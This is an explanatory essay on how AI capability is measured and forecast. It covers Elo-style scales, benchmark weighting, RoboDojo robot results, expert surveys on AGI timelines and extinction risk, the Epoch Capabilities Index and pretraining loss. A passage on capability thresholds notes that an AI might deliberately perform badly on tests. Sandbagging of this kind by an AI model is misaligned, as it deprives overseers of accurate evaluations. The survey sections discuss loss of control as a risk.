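R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B, and E is A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. In a game without draws, E is A's probability of winning. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. E depends only on the gap between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change it. Elo is therefore an interval scale, so a player rated 2,800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1,400.

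The formula is the Rasch model in different units, with an opponent in place of the test question. It also makes the kind of prediction Michell wanted to see tested. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 points above C, then A should score 91% against C. Real players could violate this prediction. In an extreme case, A would usually beat B, B would usually beat C and C would usually beat A, and no set of ratings could predict all three results.

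With Elo ratings, "exponential" can have a definite meaning. If a chess program gains 400 points a year, its odds of beating an opponent who never improves multiply by ten each year, ignoring draws. Its progress is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds.

Elo ratings can be compared only within one game, and only among players linked by a chain of games. A 400-point lead means the same expected score in chess and in Go, but chess points can't be converted into Go points. Games also differ in how much they reward extra skill. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so even a superintelligence couldn't build up a large rating lead over a careful adult. Elo ratings could be set up for hacking or persuasion, and they would help predict the results of contests held under the same rules, but they would not measure how much a given lead matters in a struggle over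 who controls a country.

### Who is ahead when there are several abilities

With more than one ability, even the ranking can become unstable. Take an AI and a human team with these invented scores:

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Strategy | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 71 |
| Human team | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 63.5 |

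Changing the weights can change who is ahead without any change in performance. The team is ahead when hacking, persuasion and strategy count equally, but the AI is ahead when hacking counts for half, persuasion for a fifth and strategy for three-tenths.

Equal weights are not a neutral choice either, because the result still depends on the scale within each domain. Squaring all six scores keeps the order in every domain, but the equal-weight averages become about 4,433 for the AI and 4,242 for the team, so the AI is now ahead.

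*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five categories. Generalization tasks vary the objects and surroundings, long-horizon tasks have many steps, and open tasks test whether the robot can follow a wide range of instructions. The other two categories are precision and memory. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five category scores.

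In September 2026 the top scorer was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares it with DM0.5, the best specialised robot model on the leaderboard. The last row of the table below leaves out the open category.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 33.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 12.7 | 24.8 |
| Long-horizon | 21.5 | 33.7 |
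| Memory | 43.0 | 47.7 |
| Open | 34.4 | 2.4 |
| Average of all five | 29.0 | 24.9 |
| Average without "open" | 27.6 | 30.5 |

DM0.5 was better in three of the five categories but could hardly do the open tasks. The open category counts for 20% of the benchmark's total. If the other four categories share the remaining weight equally, Astra comes first only when the open category counts for more than about 8%.

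Astra's first place did depend heavily on the design of the benchmark, as the robotics publication Understanding Robots concluded, but the choice of categories mattered more than individual tasks. Understanding Robots suggested that even a couple more tasks of the kind Astra was bad at might have put another model ahead. Two might well not have been enough. If two were added to the eight precision tasks, and Astra scored zero on both while DM0.5 scored 100, Astra would still lead by 28.5 to 27.9, because precision is only a fifth of the total.

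People also use the word "intelligent" loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but R&D World reported that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis put it third, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra had excellent results in computer use, cybersecurity and science, and an index that gave those enough weight might have put it first.

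In a risk estimate, the weight given to each ability should depend on the harm in question. If a disaster would require both hacking and persuasion, any weighted average may be unsuitable, because great skill at hacking might not make up for an inability to persuade anyone.

### Being ahead on everything

Good's ultraintelligent machine ranks above people whatever weights are chosen, because it is ahead of them at every intellectual activity. Economists and decision theorists call this dominance. One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The dominant system also stays ahead under any rescaling of the separate scores that keeps their order, because each term in its total is still at least as large as the matching term in the other system's total.

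A real example comes from RoboDojo (Chen et al., July 2026), which compared 30 robot-control models with three experts who operated the simulated robot through virtual reality. The experts completed 64% to 88% of attempts, depending on the category, while no model exceeded 15% in any category. The experts therefore rank above every model, however the categories are weighted.

That lead did not last long. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 practise each RoboDojo task and keep notes and code from its attempts. Its average success rate on layouts it hadn't seen rose from 26.4% to 84.1%, above the 76.0% the human experts had averaged in July. The higher average doesn't establish that the agent now dominates the experts, since it could be well ahead in some categories and behind in others.

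Dominance is a limited basis for claims about superintelligence. It becomes harder to achieve as one adds dimensions, because a single task on which people remain better is enough to break it. It also gives only an order, so an AI that is slightly better than people at everything dominates them just as one that is far better does. But an AI doesn't need to dominate people to be dangerous. It might be enough to be far better at hacking and biology, even if it is very bad at hanging up mugs.

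### Will AI reach recognisable levels of intelligence?

Some writers on AI safety argue that these problems undermine a common plan for avoiding disaster. People rarely say that AI has an IQ, but they draw graphs of AI progress with no unit on the vertical axis, and expect AI to pass recognisable levels, such as "as smart as a dog" or "as smart as a junior programmer". They therefore expect that governments will still have time to act once AI is clearly getting too capable and has perhaps caused some limited harm.

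IQ is informative about people because human abilities are correlated, so a few tests help to predict how someone will do at other things. AI abilities have repeatedly arrived in an order nobody would expect from a person. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and language models passed professional exams while still failing to count the letters in a word. According to this argument against placing AI on a single scale of intelligence, there is no scale on which to mark the dangerous level, and anyone who waits for AI to reach it may wait too long.

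Recent results suggest that AI models can acquire abilities in a different order from people. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that on RoboDojo the same model stacked blocks in 86% of attempts but never managed to hang up a mug, which a person who could do that mathematics could almost certainly do.

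AI abilities are at least partly correlated, and the argument goes too far if it denies this. Understanding Robots observes that results on language-model benchmarks vary mostly along one or two dimensions, which is why evaluators can summarise them in a single number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It attributes this partly to the major developers all focusing on the same things, mainly coding and long computer tasks. Robotics companies tend to train for particular jobs, and no comparable summary exists for robots.

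But correlation doesn't make levels predictable, because we can't use it to tell which new ability will appear next or what score will accompany it.

A strong correlation between AI abilities could even make an early warning less likely. The hope for a warning depends on AI becoming able to do limited damage some time before it can do irreversible damage. If hacking, deception and strategic planning improve together, they may reach a dangerous level at nearly the same time, leaving little or no period in which only one of them is dangerous. So someone who believes firmly in a general AI intelligence has less reason to expect an early warning, and the case against relying on such a warning doesn't depend on the premise that AI has no IQ.

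It is better to set thresholds for particular abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. Developers can test whether an AI has crossed one without needing a scale of intelligence. These thresholds can still fail if nobody builds a good enough test, the testers don't get the best performance out of the AI, or the AI deliberately does badly. Even a perfect test wouldn't help if people moved the threshold once an AI crossed it.

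## How definitions change forecasts and risk probabilities

A forecaster who distrusts the word "intelligence" can define a milestone by what machines can do. Surveys of AI researchers have done this since 2016, but the researchers' answers still vary greatly with the wording of the question.

### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to questions about two milestones:

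- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor is possible when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury. It put each question to a random subset of respondents, and 1,714 answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Each person gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

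An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but its forecast date is 69 years later.

The gap appears in other surveys too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which covers the 2016 round, reports much later dates for occupations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives dates of 2042 and 2098 for the latest round, from December 2024.

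Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only people who got the task question were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some may also have pictured companies actually replacing their workers, despite the instruction.

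Vagueness about intelligence is a poor explanation, because neither definition relies on the word, though one milestone has it in its name. People seem to have answered from a mental picture the question prompted, and a precise definition doesn't guarantee that the picture matches it.

The form of the question changed the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years in which the probability of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the probability by certain years. The first group forecast a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group forecast a 50% chance within 34 years.

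One remedy is to quote a range of years instead of a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two milestones and suggests saying that experts give full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This summarizes the researchers' answers more fairly, though pooling can't show which researchers had the better picture in mind.

### Four questions about extinction

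AI Impacts also varied the wording of its questions about catastrophe. It asked everyone to divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It then asked each person one of three more direct questions. In the table, "disempowerment" means disempowerment of humanity as permanent and severe as extinction.

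| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run impact, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

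Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third probability should not be higher than the second. Yet its median is twice as high. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% reflects a small difference in responses. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance when the question was about AI advances, and 51% did when it was about losing control. Because people like round numbers, many chose 5% or 10%, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from one to the other.

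The same caution applies to changes over time. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so it would be misleading to say that researchers now think the risk is twice as high.

Other people's answers can be far less stable. In a related experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of other unlikely events. A drop of that size would turn 5% into one in 20 million. AI researchers' training may protect them from such swings, but nobody ran the same test on them in this survey.

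Forecasts also depend on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In this study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or losses of more than $100 billion. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina would qualify. The study's result is therefore not necessarily more pessimistic than a 5% chance of extinction at any time, because a person could consistently give such a catastrophe a high probability and extinction almost none.

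### A more detailed milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events over short periods. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

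1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The definition also fixes the human baseline at performance in 2025. Otherwise the standard could rise as professionals used AI to get better at their jobs.

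The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming that it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with 2047 as the median year. The experts' figures imply a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050, so reporting that they expect it by then leaves out the assumption. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts gave a conditional chance of 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts that point at about 2057.

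This milestone is easier than high-level machine intelligence in several ways. It leaves out physical work, lets the AI fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person. That would suggest an earlier date, yet AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The two groups contain different people, and "commercially available" is a stricter condition than "feasible", so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the definition. Still, the differences in definition make putting the dates on one chart as forecasts of "human-level AI" risky.

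Under the institute's rule, AGI exists when more than half of the panel agree that it does. This provides a way to settle the question, but it makes the forecast partly about the panel's opinion. A panellist could doubt that a system met the definition and still be confident that most of the others would accept it. The institute had already had a similar problem with *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, which it revised after readers noticed that it had presented forecasts of what panellists would answer as if they were ordinary probabilities.

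### Disagreement about the same event

If vague terms caused most of the disagreement about AI risk, people forecasting the same event by the same date should largely agree. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, offered a way to test this. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that 169 forecasters took part, with incentives to forecast carefully and to persuade each other.

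One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. These are the median answers, with the range of statistical uncertainty around each median:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

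*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI experts' median forecast was about eight times the superforecasters'. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's view much.

Extinction is a very clear outcome, so most of this gap probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the question. The disagreement also extends beyond AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a summary of the tournament, reports median forecasts for human extinction by 2100 from any cause of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a more general difference in how the two groups treat unlikely disasters.

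The institute examined the disagreement further through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (Rosenberg, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). In April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The two groups' medians were about 20 percentage points apart. Participants also looked for nearer-term questions whose answers might bring their estimates closer, but the organisers calculated that learning the answer to one such question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

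The two groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute was about how soon the harm would come and whether it would amount to an existential catastrophe. A debate about whether AI is "dangerous" would hide this. Better definitions helped the two groups see where they disagreed, although they still did not agree.

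A critic could answer that the forecasters shared a definition of the outcome but not of its cause. Two people can mean the same thing by "extinction" while imagining very different AI systems. In a small pilot by the evaluation group METR (2025) and the institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of AI under several hypothetical scenarios. METR noted that people still disagree a good deal about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply. Some expect the automation of AI research to transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. A better measure of ability would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the conversion step.

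### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a record of past cases nor an accepted theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these forecasters are left with personal judgment, and that expressing it as a percentage makes speculation look like measurement.

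A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions reveals little about their accuracy on very rare events. Suppose one person gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the disasters happens, the second person looks better, but there was a 37% chance of that outcome even if the first person was exactly right. Probabilities of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast if extinction happened.

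Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for unique events. Hickman argues that probabilities make people accountable for their predictions about AI and can complement scenario planning. The accountability argument is strongest for predictions that can be checked within a few years.

A second reply is that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The question is fair, because a government that rejects a burdensome precaution is acting as though the risk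 is too low to justify it, even if nobody states a probability.

But the probability estimate doesn't always have to be precise. A commenter on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog suggested starting with the decision and working out how high the probability would have to be to change it. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of extinction is above 0.1%. The tournament's superforecasters, at 0.38%, and its AI experts, at 3%, should both support it. If the threshold is 1%, only the AI experts should support it, and if it is 10%, neither group should. The eightfold gap between their estimates affects the decision only when the threshold lies between 0.38% and 3%.

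Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% should get little weight on its own, particularly when a change of wording can double the median estimate. Their argument applies less to a decision that would be the same at any probability between 0.3% and 5%.

### Forecasts that came due

Forecasts about defined quantities with near dates can be checked, and many of them have now come due. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened, and included his own. These are some of the results from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*:

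| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a long-open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

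According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had given the mathematics milestone a 7% chance of being reached by the end of 2027.

Todd blames some of the errors on choosing the wrong scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and Todd had not fully allowed for that. This pattern can't hold near the top of the range, since a score of 60% can't double.

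Some groups of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for some other tests were also close, although the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. The misses in Todd's list are also not independent, because many have the same cause. AI progress sped up after 2024, and forecasters were unsure whether the faster trend would last.

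Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't show their extinction estimates are too low, because the benchmark results don't test their views about what a powerful AI would do or whether people could stop it. A forecaster whose 0.38% depended on powerful AI being many decades away should probably raise it. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

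## Single-number measures of AI capability and what they miss

Many of the difficulties with sizes, rankings and milestones would shrink if one number predicted how well an AI model does at nearly everything. The two serious candidates are a capability index, which is computed from a model's results on many benchmarks, and pretraining loss, which is a base model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. At the end of 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether pretraining loss could serve as a speed limit for the whole industry.

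### The general factor in language models

The best case for using a single number starts from the positive correlation between scores on different tests. Psychologists summarise this pattern in people with a general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance (a measure of how much test takers' scores differ).

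Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a general factor that accounts for about 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

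Krakauer's method looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. The arithmetic is simple if every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. With K tests,

share of variance = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five unrelated tests would give 20%, because the sum can always capture at least the variance of one test, which is a fifth of the total. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.875, the figure would be 90%.

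Some of the correlation between benchmark scores arises because the models were released at different times. In a group of children aged 2 to 12, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly because both increase with age, even though growing taller doesn't improve vocabulary. Similarly, models released years apart differ on almost every test, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, warns that this inflates the correlations between benchmarks that span long periods.

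Krakauer also found that among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for only 64%. The drop may be real, but four models is a very small sample. Their scores can vary in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

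The correlations also extend across subjects. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at other subjects too, at least those that have benchmarks.

The cause of this correlation is harder to establish. Krakauer distinguishes the correlation itself from the theory that a single capacity produces it, a theory psychologists have disputed for a century. Tests that draw on overlapping sets of small skills would correlate even if no such capacity existed. Developers also train language models on much the same internet text and try to raise their scores on the same benchmarks, which are further reasons for the scores to correlate. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had measured "achievement", because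 they found little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with another 2023 study that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI turned the general factor into an ongoing measurement, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which addresses the problem that no single benchmark can compare a model from 2021 with one from 2026. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%.

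The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that test makers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The Rasch model is the simplest member of the family. Ho and colleagues apply a slightly richer version to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − D))

- θ is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%.
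- a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with an ability of 2 should score 50%, one with 2.5 should score 73%, and one with 3 should score 88%. If the slope were 6, the model with an ability of 2.5 would score 95%. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well if they are near its difficulty, but it can't usefully compare models far above or below it.

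A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models share benchmarks with both.

Using only one number per model, θ, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. That is impressive for such a simple method, but the θ values were partly fitted to those same scores.

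The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the ability scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

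Ratios between scores depend on where the scale puts zero, as with temperatures in Celsius. In the paper, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so GPT-5 looks 66% better. On Epoch AI's public scale, they score about 126 and 150, so GPT-5 looks 19% better. Ho and colleagues accept that a score of 3 has no clear meaning on its own, and suggest comparing gaps, such as describing a new model as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than an old one.

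Gaps between scores are better justified, but they depend on the logistic curve. The formula assumes that, on every benchmark, going from 50% to 73% is the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%. A somewhat different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and yield different gaps. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, although the questions would be the same.

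### What sped up in 2024

Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had grown by 0.69 a year since April 2024, in the paper's units, almost twice the rate of 0.35 a year in the two years before.

Changing the zero or the unit can't create or remove this acceleration, because it would change both rates by the same factor, but chance could. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting accelerations on invented data with a perfectly steady trend, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The method required the rate to double, and the real data fell just short of that.

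A change in the mix of benchmarks could also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose models improve steadily at both mathematics and spatial puzzles, but faster at mathematics. If most of the new, difficult benchmarks are about mathematics, the index will start to climb faster even though models are improving at each skill at the same rate as before.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same acceleration in four measures and found it in three, the index, the time horizon, and a combined score on mathematics benchmarks. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as for other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed one.

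All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Developers did much more of this training from 2024 onwards. So there is good evidence that AI progress sped up in the subjects where developers put in the most effort. This is weak support for the claim that general intelligence began growing twice as fast, and it has little bearing on skills such as persuasion.

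The shape of the trend depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that a steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale corresponds to a time horizon that becomes 7.6 times as long each year, so progress that is linear on their scale is exponential when measured in hours.

Anthropic computes its own version of the index from internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, so outsiders can't fully reproduce it. An estimated acceleration can also depend heavily on one model. When Anthropic added Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends on a jump between two models released two months apart, and the next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend.

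### What remains after the general factor

If the general factor captured everything except noise, removing it would leave no systematic pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this on the data behind the index. The largest component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant, but it had a recognisable pattern, with high scores going to models that were good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks but relatively bad at understanding images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

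Anthropic concentrated on making Claude good at programming and long computer tasks. If a single underlying ability determined performance on every task, this effort should have made Claude just as strong at advanced mathematics, but it apparently didn't.

Epoch AI uses the result to compare two worlds. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single ability, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and models get better at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the training. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI says, and the large sums developers spend on specialised training data are somewhat better evidence.

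The difference matters for estimating risk. In the deep world, great progress in mathematics would be a warning about cyberattacks and deception. It would be much less of one in the contingent world, where a forecaster would want to know what developers are training for. A forecaster can't tell from a general index which of these worlds we are in.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that their developers haven't prepared them for, and seeing whether the results follow the general factor. Robotics might be a reasonable candidate. GPT-6 Astra is excellent at mathematics but clumsy at controlling robots, which looks more like what one would expect if the general factor were contingent. However, it still came first on RoboDojo, as one would expect if the factor were deep.

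### Human profiles and real work

The Epoch index does not rate humans. Adding them would be awkward because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI models, while others are the reverse, so no single set of difficulty ratings would suit both.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. As Krakauer notes, they based this on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human mental abilities. Their score gives equal weight to ten domains, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

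The ten separate results are more informative than the total. Both models scored about zero at storing new long-term memories, which would be a severe disability in an employee. A system that was perfect in the other nine domains would get 90% even if it couldn't remember anything from one day to the next. The total measures how much of an educated adult's range an AI covers. Because it can't exceed 100%, it can't measure how far an AI has surpassed that adult, which is what claims about superintelligence are about.

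A high score under either approach does not guarantee good work. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own research. Its staff graded the results by hand against what they would expect from an employee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two are nearly tied on Epoch's index. No model reached an employee's standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

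This was one organisation's work, and hand grading is less repeatable than marking a benchmark. But a 17-point gap between models with almost the same index score seems too large to attribute to the graders alone. Most benchmarks supply a clear question and a way to recognise the right answer, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding which question to ask and whether an answer is good enough. A company choosing between these two models would have learned more from a week's trial than from the index.

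### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

Pretraining loss is a measure of a different kind, since nobody has to choose a set of tasks or write any questions. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

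loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token), summed over N tokens

Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. Here the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

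In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of the models' training. Pachocki linked several values to abilities that had appeared at about the same time. The third column of the table converts each log-perplexity into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

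| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

The difference between a chatbot and a system that solves problems mathematicians had been stuck on is only 10 percentage points, from 37% to 47%.

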